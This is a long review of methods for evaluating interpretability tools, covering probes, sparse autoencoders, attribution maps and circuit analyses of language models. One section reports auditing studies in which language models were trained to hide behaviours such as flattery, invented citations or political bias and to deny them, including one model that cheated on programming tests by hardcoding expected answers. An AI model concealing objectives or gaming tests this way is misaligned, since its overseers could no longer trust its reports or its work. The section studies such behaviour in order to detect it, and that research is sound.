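The random tags have drawn criticism for being unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy is memorisation, which isn't what the real task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, within 20 points of its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested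 the opposite. The paper concludes that success on a control task doesn't always come from the probe alone, because the model's own activity can make random tags easier to learn.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for the probe's effort without tuning the probe for selectivity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the model's activity are equivalent controls.

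None of this shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) addresses that by training a model on data in which the property never varies. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it keeps only examples in which every sentence is in the past tense. Tense can't help the model with these examples, so a probe that still finds tense has found something the task didn't require.

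### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon into a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. This happened because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of tests. A scan covers a very large number of small regions, and if each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, some will pass.

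*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activity that correlated with positive or negative reviews. They deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and several patterns in several layers came out as significant. They don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. A probe trained on the same activity also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

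The second result is harder to dismiss because the probe can predict sentiment. A random network still produces different activity for different words, so a probe can probably learn that "terrible" tends to appear in bad reviews. It would be a mistake to credit BERT's training with the probe's success.

The paper's remedy is to compare the result with random networks instead of with guessing. The evaluator runs the same method on B copies of the network with random weights, gives each a score T, such as the probe's accuracy, and computes

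p = (1 + number of random networks with T at or above the real network's) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe on the real network is 80% accurate, and 4 of 99 random networks reach 80% or more. Then p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If training had made no difference, a p-value this low would turn up at most 5% of the time. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real network as one of the candidates and keeps p above zero. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a test with only 20 can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

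### Significant but small

A low p-value gives little information about how much the training contributed. If all 99 random networks instead scored between 78% and 79%, while the real one still scored 80%, p would be 0.01, its lowest possible value, but training would have added only one or two percentage points. Someone who compared the same 80% with the 50% expected from a coin toss would have credited the model with 30 points.

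*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three trials in which comparing a trained model with 100 random networks makes a difference. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of the model.

The second trial looked for parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than random. The test measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already available from the individual words and remains after a pass through random layers.

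In the third trial, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160M, a small language model, as it processed their names. The null models in this trial kept the trained vectors that represent each word, and only the later layers were random. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. In the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, mostly because the random models differed so little from one another.

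The third trial also shows that the choice of null model changes what is being tested. The researchers kept the trained word vectors, so they tested whether the later layers added anything. If they had randomized the word vectors too, they would have tested whether the model learned any geography at all. The paper recommends that authors report which null model they used, and calls passing such a test "a low bar", partly because several incompatible explanations can all pass it.

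### Sparse autoencoders on a problem with known answers

SAEs have also had trouble with negative controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a result from Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers had random weights, but the SAEs still found features that looked interpretable. Those features couldn't reflect anything the transformers had learned, but they may reflect the text, since even a random network responds differently to a legal document and a recipe.

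Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the problem with two experiments. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which features are active for a given input, and the decoder holds a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activity:

activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where z is how active a feature is (usually zero) and d is its direction. Researchers hope that the directions match features the model really uses, but in a real model nobody knows what those are.

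The first experiment therefore used artificial activity with known features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them together. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, which helped it by matching how the data was made. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others.

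| SAE design | Variation explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |
| TopK | about 71% | 43% |

Most of the recovered features were the very common ones. The contrast was sharper when all features were equally common, with BatchTopK closely matching 3 of the 3,200 directions and TopK recovering 99.9% of them. In such a small space, many wrong sets of directions can add up to roughly the right total, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

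TopK allows only a fixed number of active features for each input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this limit leaves it less room to find substitutes. It also came closest to the true features on another artificial dataset, where features were correlated. But they call the advantage an artefact of the simplified set-up, because TopK did not stand out on real language models.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about TopK. The researchers reworded sentences without changing their meaning and checked whether the same features stayed active. As they raised the number of features allowed to be active per input from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature survived rewording fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Some rare features may properly depend on wording, so not every loss is a fault. An extra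 training objective raised survival by almost nine percentage points.

### Partly random SAEs on real language models

In the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three versions in which one half of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. The first version kept the feature directions fixed. The second let them move, but only while their cosine similarity with their starting points was at least 0.8. The third fixed the weights that determine what each feature responds to. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned real features, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher.

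The published scores are close. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Interpretability measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description of a feature, when that feature is active. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether someone can swap features so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

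These figures don't all come from the same partly random SAE, however, as the results for one design on Gemma show.

| Version | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Responses random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random version matches the trained SAE on everything. Across all models and designs, the trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training helps, but often by less than people would assume from the trained SAE's score alone.

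The partly random SAEs are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a different, learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of closely matching a given true feature, but it could still partly align with one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

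The bigger problem with the interpretability result is that the score depends on when a feature is active, which the two versions with random directions were free to learn. The proper null model for this score is the third version, with random responses. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the trained SAE's average of 0.90 seems to reflect something it learned.

The case against the editing score is stronger. On Llama, one version with random directions explained none of the variation and did no better than guessing on probing, but its editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. A score of about 0.5 on that model is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found anything.

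Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. That seems right. They recommend training all three partly random versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score.

### Scores that separate trained from untrained SAEs

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for scores that pass this kind of control. Using two image models, they compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activity. One existing score, which measures whether a feature responds to similar images, barely differed among the three. Another, which measures whether images close together in the original model stay close in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

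Two new scores did separate trained SAEs from the controls. The first matches each label that people have given to images, such as "striped belly" for a bird, with the small group of features that fits it best. The second uses pairs of images that differ in one respect. For example, an image generator changes a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and the evaluator checks whether the features matched to "spotted" switch on and those matched to "plain" switch off. The second score was clearly positive for trained SAEs and close to zero for both controls.

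So trained SAEs, at least for images, contain something that random ones lack, and an evaluator can detect it. But the two scores require labelled images, so they miss any real feature that nobody has labelled. Klotz and colleagues' null models also had no trained half, which made them an easier control than those of Korznikov and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the new scores would distinguish fully trained SAEs from partly random ones.

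The share of variation explained was significantly higher for the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons with partly random versions, so this score passes the harder control. But passing doesn't settle whether the score measures the right thing. On the artificial data, three designs explained 71% of the variation but missed more than 90% of the true features.

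## Testing the method on a model with a known flaw or mechanism

Evaluators can test an explanation method by building a model that relies on something they chose, usually a cue it ought to ignore, and checking whether the method reveals it. This is a positive control, like testing an instrument on water with a known amount of lead added. If the instrument misses that lead, its clean readings on other samples mean little. Gilpin and colleagues include this kind of test among their four evaluations, as the ability to detect biased models. The artificial data with 3,200 known directions tested SAEs on the same principle, and InterpBench, a set of small networks with known circuits, tests methods for finding circuits.

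A model may ignore a cue planted in its training data, so the evaluator first has to confirm, without using the explanation method, that the model relies on the cue.

### Captioned pictures

Gilpin and colleagues take their example from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), in which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a word written at the bottom. For one network, the word always named the right class. For the others, a random word replaced it with some fixed probability.

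Each network could learn from the picture, the caption or both, so Kim and colleagues tested all four on pictures without captions. If accuracy fell, the network had relied on the caption. For cucumbers, the networks trained on unreliable captions did better in this test, so reliable captions had apparently made the others rely less on the picture. For cabs, even the network whose captions were always right relied mainly on the picture. An evaluator who assumed that this network used the caption would have faulted a correct explanation for not mentioning the caption.

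The method on trial was TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters to a class. The user collects examples of the concept, and a simple classifier learns to separate the network's activity on them from its activity on random pictures. This gives a direction in the activity that stands for the concept. Then

TCAV score = (pictures of the class whose class score rises when the activity moves in that direction) / (all pictures of the class).

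The scores for "caption" and "picture" closely followed the results of the test without captions. Saliency maps of the same networks did much worse. Fifty people studied the maps and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

The test without captions shows whether a network can do without them, but not whether it ignores a caption that is present. Writing "cucumber" on a picture of a cab would check this more directly.

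### Known and unknown cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a background cue by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two ideal maps. Similarity to the first ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, and they concluded that the methods had found the flaw. But they had built this ideal map partly from each method's own map of the empty background, which makes a high score easier to get. The second ideal map marked the whole background. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared scored highest against the first but by far the lowest against the second, both below 0.1.

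Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. When shown the maps, they gave the flawed model a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the method, and a normal model 3 or 4. Most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the flawed model.

These users could see the background, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when nobody knows which cue to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm the flaw, they added the cue to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a model flawed if more than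 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the flawed model's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. No method reliably revealed the blur. The methods also produced false alarms, because normal models' maps often highlighted the tag. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal model's maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the flawed model's (0.71).

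Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only have images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps for flawed and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods don't reveal unknown cues. But by their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so three of the four methods did produce different maps. The scores don't measure whether a person would recognise the difference as a fault.

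A study addressed that by warning only some of its 200 participants about possible false cues. The table gives the participants' median willingness to recommend each model, again from 1 to 5.

| Explanation shown | Unwarned: normal model | Unwarned: flawed model | Warned: normal model | Warned: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
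| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. "Ineffective" is a slightly harsh summary of the other results, since SmoothGrad and TCAV made even unwarned participants more doubtful of the flawed model, but a median of 3 would not be enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

### Information that people can't see

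Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their own trial, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of a perfect 1 on the measure for known cues. They proposed training a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a flawed model. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes, used 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on the other 60.

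The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps, depending on the cue, and 80% to 89% with influential training images. It often succeeded even on pictures without the cue. So the explanations do carry information about the flaw, often in a form people don't notice. But the classifier learned from many labelled examples of the flaw it was looking for, an advantage no auditor has.

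This can happen in the loan model if the postcode is the planted flaw and the explanation method removes one fact at a time. Both of these applicants live in a favoured postcode and have long employment.

| Income | Score | Score without the favoured postcode | Importance given to the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| low | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The method would appear to miss the flaw if an evaluator tested only the first applicant, and to find it if they tested only the second. Averaging across applicants doesn't necessarily help. If nine in ten people in favoured postcodes have high incomes, the postcode's average importance among them is 0.06, less than the 0.1 for long employment, even though long employment never changes a decision.

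A normal model, by comparison, ignores the postcode and adds 0.6 only for high income. For the first applicant, the method gives the postcode zero importance in both models. But it gives her income 0.6 in the normal model and zero in the flawed one, where the postcode still adds the 0.6 when her income is removed. A classifier trained on such pairs would quickly learn to use this difference. A person checking for postcode bias would probably look at the postcode, see a zero and stop looking. Testing low-income applicants in favoured postcodes would expose the flaw, but a person would know to choose them only if they already suspected the postcode.

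### A watermark that doesn't matter

The false alarms cast doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a relevance map like theirs is good evidence that a model relies on the feature it highlights. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, and on none.

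They confirmed that only the first condition produced a flaw. Those networks scored 0.92 at ranking dogs above cats on similar pictures (0.5 is chance), but only 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Networks from the second condition scored 0.89 on both sets.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. Across five attribution methods, including the one from the horse example, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the watermarked area received. Whether the watermark was associated with dogs in the training data explained at most 3%. Even for networks trained without watermarks, the maps highlighted the watermark, much as an edge detector would.

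Clark and colleagues ignored the plus and minus signs of the scores. The signs had mattered in the earlier tests with random weights, so signed maps might separate the conditions better. But a highlighted watermark isn't enough to show that the model relies on it. The evaluator also needs maps of the same pictures from a model trained without the flaw.

### Suppressor variables

Watermarks that are equally common in photos of cats and dogs raise a subtler problem, because a good model might still use them, for example to subtract the watermark from the fur underneath. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it is not associated with the outcome but helps the model remove noise from another input that is.

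*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. Let y be the outcome, x₂ a variable unrelated to y, and x₁ = y − x₂. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which equals y exactly. It weights x₁ and x₂ equally, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting y. In a medical version, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

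LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other methods give importance to suppressors. They score better on deletion tests for doing so, because removing the patient's age does make the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues object that users will draw false conclusions. A doctor may decide that age is a risk factor. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex may conclude that it discriminates, even though the model might use that input only to remove the effect of sex from a distorted test score. Haufe and colleagues want methods to give importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome, at least when people use the results for such purposes. The problem arises even in simple models, since the sum x₁ + x₂ is about as readable as a model can be.

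One reply is that an explanation faithful to the model should mention x₂, because changing that input alone changes the output. Haufe and colleagues answer that in the real world a change in x₂ would also change x₁, leaving the output the same. Both claims are true, since the first is about the formula and the second is about the world. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know how the formula uses them.

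Their requirement can also exclude too much. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that inputs with no importance one at a time can matter in combination. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone gives any information about the alarm, so a rule that tested each input separately would give importance to neither, even though together they determine whether the alarm sounds.

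For a planted-flaw test, the evaluator should therefore record separately whether the cue predicts the outcome and whether the model uses it.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

Recent positive controls use language models that developers have trained to behave badly and hide it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams uncovered such a model's hidden objective. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI investigator instead.

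The test used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training taught them not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

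| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of an answer in the model's mouth, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did almost four percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

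SAEs helped little overall but made a large difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. It noticed this in 14 runs with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and in 15 with either of two tools that used only prompts.

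An investigator can fail even when the tool has produced useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found this gap between useful evidence and a correct guess with several tools, though a more capable investigator might narrow it.

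### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

The results also depend on how the developers planted the behaviour. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

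Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When a fresh model learned the quirk by imitating one of these models, the figure fell to 16.3%, although the quirk was about as strong. It was 10.8% for models whose developers had worked the quirk into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the usual training texts are stylistically odd and leave traces that the tools detect. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so these gaps may differ in larger models. The researchers recommend testing each tool on models built in many ways but with equally strong quirks. They warn that the best results came from comparing a model with its version before the quirk, and auditors of a real system may not have that earlier version.

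Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for odd answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

These experiments showed whether each edit substantially changed how often the behaviour occurred, so the results could be used to check predictions. Claude Opus 4.8 made the predictions after reading the conversation, either without tools or with one of three: activation oracles, SAEs, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe internal activity in sentences. None of the tools improved its predictions, nor did they help when models from two other companies made the predictions. The negative result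 is more credible because members of the team had helped invent two of the three tools.

Their explanation is that a planted quirk often appears in the internal activity as something out of place, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

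Defenders of these tools say they are better at suggesting hypotheses than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and found that Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. Their test, in which Opus had to predict the result of an experiment, excluded tools that alter the model's activity, because using one would have come close to running the experiment itself. The results therefore don't cover such tools. Nobody knows how well even a perfect tool would have done, since some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without trying it.

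## Testing explanations of a language model's internal circuits

Evaluators test claims about circuits by altering the model's activity, using the kind of tools that Karvonen and colleagues left out. A claim that certain parts of a network carry out a behaviour implies that the other parts don't matter much for it. An evaluator therefore keeps the named parts, replaces every other signal and compares the outputs with those of the untouched model. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the same part's activity on another prompt (called resampling).

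### Predicting the missing name

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues a sentence that mentions two names and then repeats one, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3% of sentences.

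GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of them are mainly responsible for the name the model outputs. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this to keep a later group of heads from copying "John", and that group copies the remaining name to the output.

To test this, they replaced the activity of all other heads with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. No name is repeated in those sentences, so the average doesn't reveal which name is right, but it preserves the grammar, including that a name should come next. They used averages rather than zeros because later parts of the network may depend on a signal's usual level. They left the MLPs, the network's other main components, running normally. The model can't do the task without them,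 so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the parts in X work normally. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and K is any set of parts taken from C. Wang and colleagues require three things:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every K.
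- Minimality: for every part v in C, there is some K without v such that also removing v from "C without K" changes F substantially.

Completeness has a narrower meaning here than it does for Gilpin and colleagues. A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts the model uses for the task, including spare ones.

The loan model shows why faithfulness isn't enough. If we treat its three facts as parts, a circuit of income and employment gives 0.9 to the applicant with a high income, a favoured postcode and long employment. The full model gives her the same score, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. When we remove income from both, the circuit's score falls to 0.3, but the full model still gives 0.9 because of her postcode. This gap of 0.6 shows that the circuit is missing a part.

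Minimality also allows for such spare parts. If the circuit contains all three facts, removing the postcode alone does not change the score. After income is removed, removing the postcode lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so the postcode belongs in the circuit.

GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

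The finished circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, and every head in it passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%. Completeness was a bigger problem. There are too many sets K to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built by a search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random sets and whole groups gave small gaps, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit is still missing something important. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to include them.

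The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it favor the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the share of cases in which the wrong name had the higher logit rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

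### Testing the job of each part

A circuit explanation usually gives each part a job, and the three criteria don't test whether those jobs are right. Wang and colleagues thought that the heads detecting the repetition pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. If so, swapping in activity from a sentence with different names in the same positions should work just as well. That swap caused less than 8% of the drop in logit difference that they got by disrupting the next group of heads. Swapping in activity from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of that drop.

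Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, turned such swaps into a general procedure:

1. State what information each signal carries, according to the explanation.
2. For each signal, find other inputs on which that information is the same.
3. Replace the signal with its activity on one of those inputs, chosen at random, and do this throughout the network.
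4. Check whether the model still behaves as before.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts about the procedure, applies it to a small language model and to a network that classifies sequences of parentheses. The test is demanding because it covers the whole explanation at once, but a vague explanation can pass easily. For example, if the explanation is that every signal carries everything about the input, it allows no swaps, so the behaviour can't change. Passing is better evidence when the explanation allows many swaps.

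The strict version also treats every path from input to output separately. This is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

### Small choices that change the score

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit for missing names and found that its faithfulness depended heavily on details of the test. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. This percentage was 87% in the original test.

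| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace individual connections between parts, not the whole output of a head | much higher |
| Use activity from another sentence, not an average | lower |
| Ignore the word positions at which the circuit says each head matters | lower |
| Compute the average from more sentences | higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the repeated name first | higher than for the opposite order |
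| Average the percentages for single sentences, not the logit differences | much higher |

The last change affects only how the score is calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The circuit recovers 80% of the model's total (4 out of 5), but the average of its recovery on each sentence (50% and 200%) is 125%.

The circuit consists of connections at particular word positions, so the most natural test keeps those connections at those positions and replaces the rest. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Scores varied widely between sentences, and some reached tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many sentences on which the circuit and the model disagree.

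Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly determines what the circuit has to explain. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its workings are known. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position, which is the same for every text. This connection counts as part of the circuit if its signal is replaced with zeros, which removes the position, but not if it is replaced with activity from another text (resampling), which changes nothing. Earlier researchers had used resampling to search for the circuit but zeros to define the right answer, and three automated methods seemed to fail. After Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the methods to work on connections and used resampling for both steps, all three found the circuit perfectly.

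This argument explains only some of the variation. Using zeros instead of averages does answer a different question about GPT-2, because zeros also remove the information that a name should come next. But the order of averaging and the number of sentences in the average don't reflect any difference in what a researcher wants to know, so the score changes they cause are a weakness of the measurement.

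Later work found similarly odd scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small model with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 means a perfect match. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits for the missing-name task carry over to reworded sentences. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with added filler, and −0.62 on sentences with a third person. The circuit was a poor match even for the sentences used to find it, so these scores don't establish that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for the variants.

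### A shared benchmark

If every team chooses its own test, nobody can tell whose method is better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore fixed the choices for everyone. Their benchmark has four tasks: missing names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed partner prompt that supplies the replacement signals. They define the faithfulness of circuit C as

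f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference in logits between the prompt's answer and its partner's, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. They measure f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plot it as a curve.

They then compute two scores, because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. The first is the area under the curve, which is high when a method finds the parts that help the model answer correctly. The second is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which is low when a method finds everything that affects the answer, including parts that work against it. Some heads in GPT-2 small, for example, lower the logit of the right name. Leaving them out of a circuit may improve the first score, but it worsens the second if the circuit then outperforms the model.

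Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the missing-name task with a known circuit, using the approach of InterpBench, the set of small networks with known circuits. This let them measure directly how well a method ranks the model's true connections above the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows this score for that model next to the second faithfulness score for two other models.

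| How the method chose connections | GPT-2 small, names (low is good) | Llama 3.1, hard science questions (low is good) | Known circuit (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | not tested | 0.28 |
| Estimating those effects from gradients (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP with averages as replacements | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
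| EAP with the estimate made in several steps (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG performed best on average across all tasks and both faithfulness scores. Most methods clearly beat random circuits, so the benchmark can separate good methods from useless ones.

The results in the last column partly conflict with those in the others. Replacing each connection in turn gave the best faithfulness on GPT-2 small but ranked the known circuit's connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections singly can miss their joint effects, as testing income and postcode separately would in the loan model. EAP with averages scored much worse than ordinary EAP for faithfulness on GPT-2 small but was slightly better at finding the known circuit. The benchmark always tests faithfulness with signals from the partner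 prompt, which, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, favours methods that search with the same signals. The columns come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Entrants improved their circuits by combining several methods and discarding parts whose contributions were unstable. Even with a common benchmark, there is no settled way to evaluate circuits. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose another evaluation framework and list benchmarking among the field's open problems.

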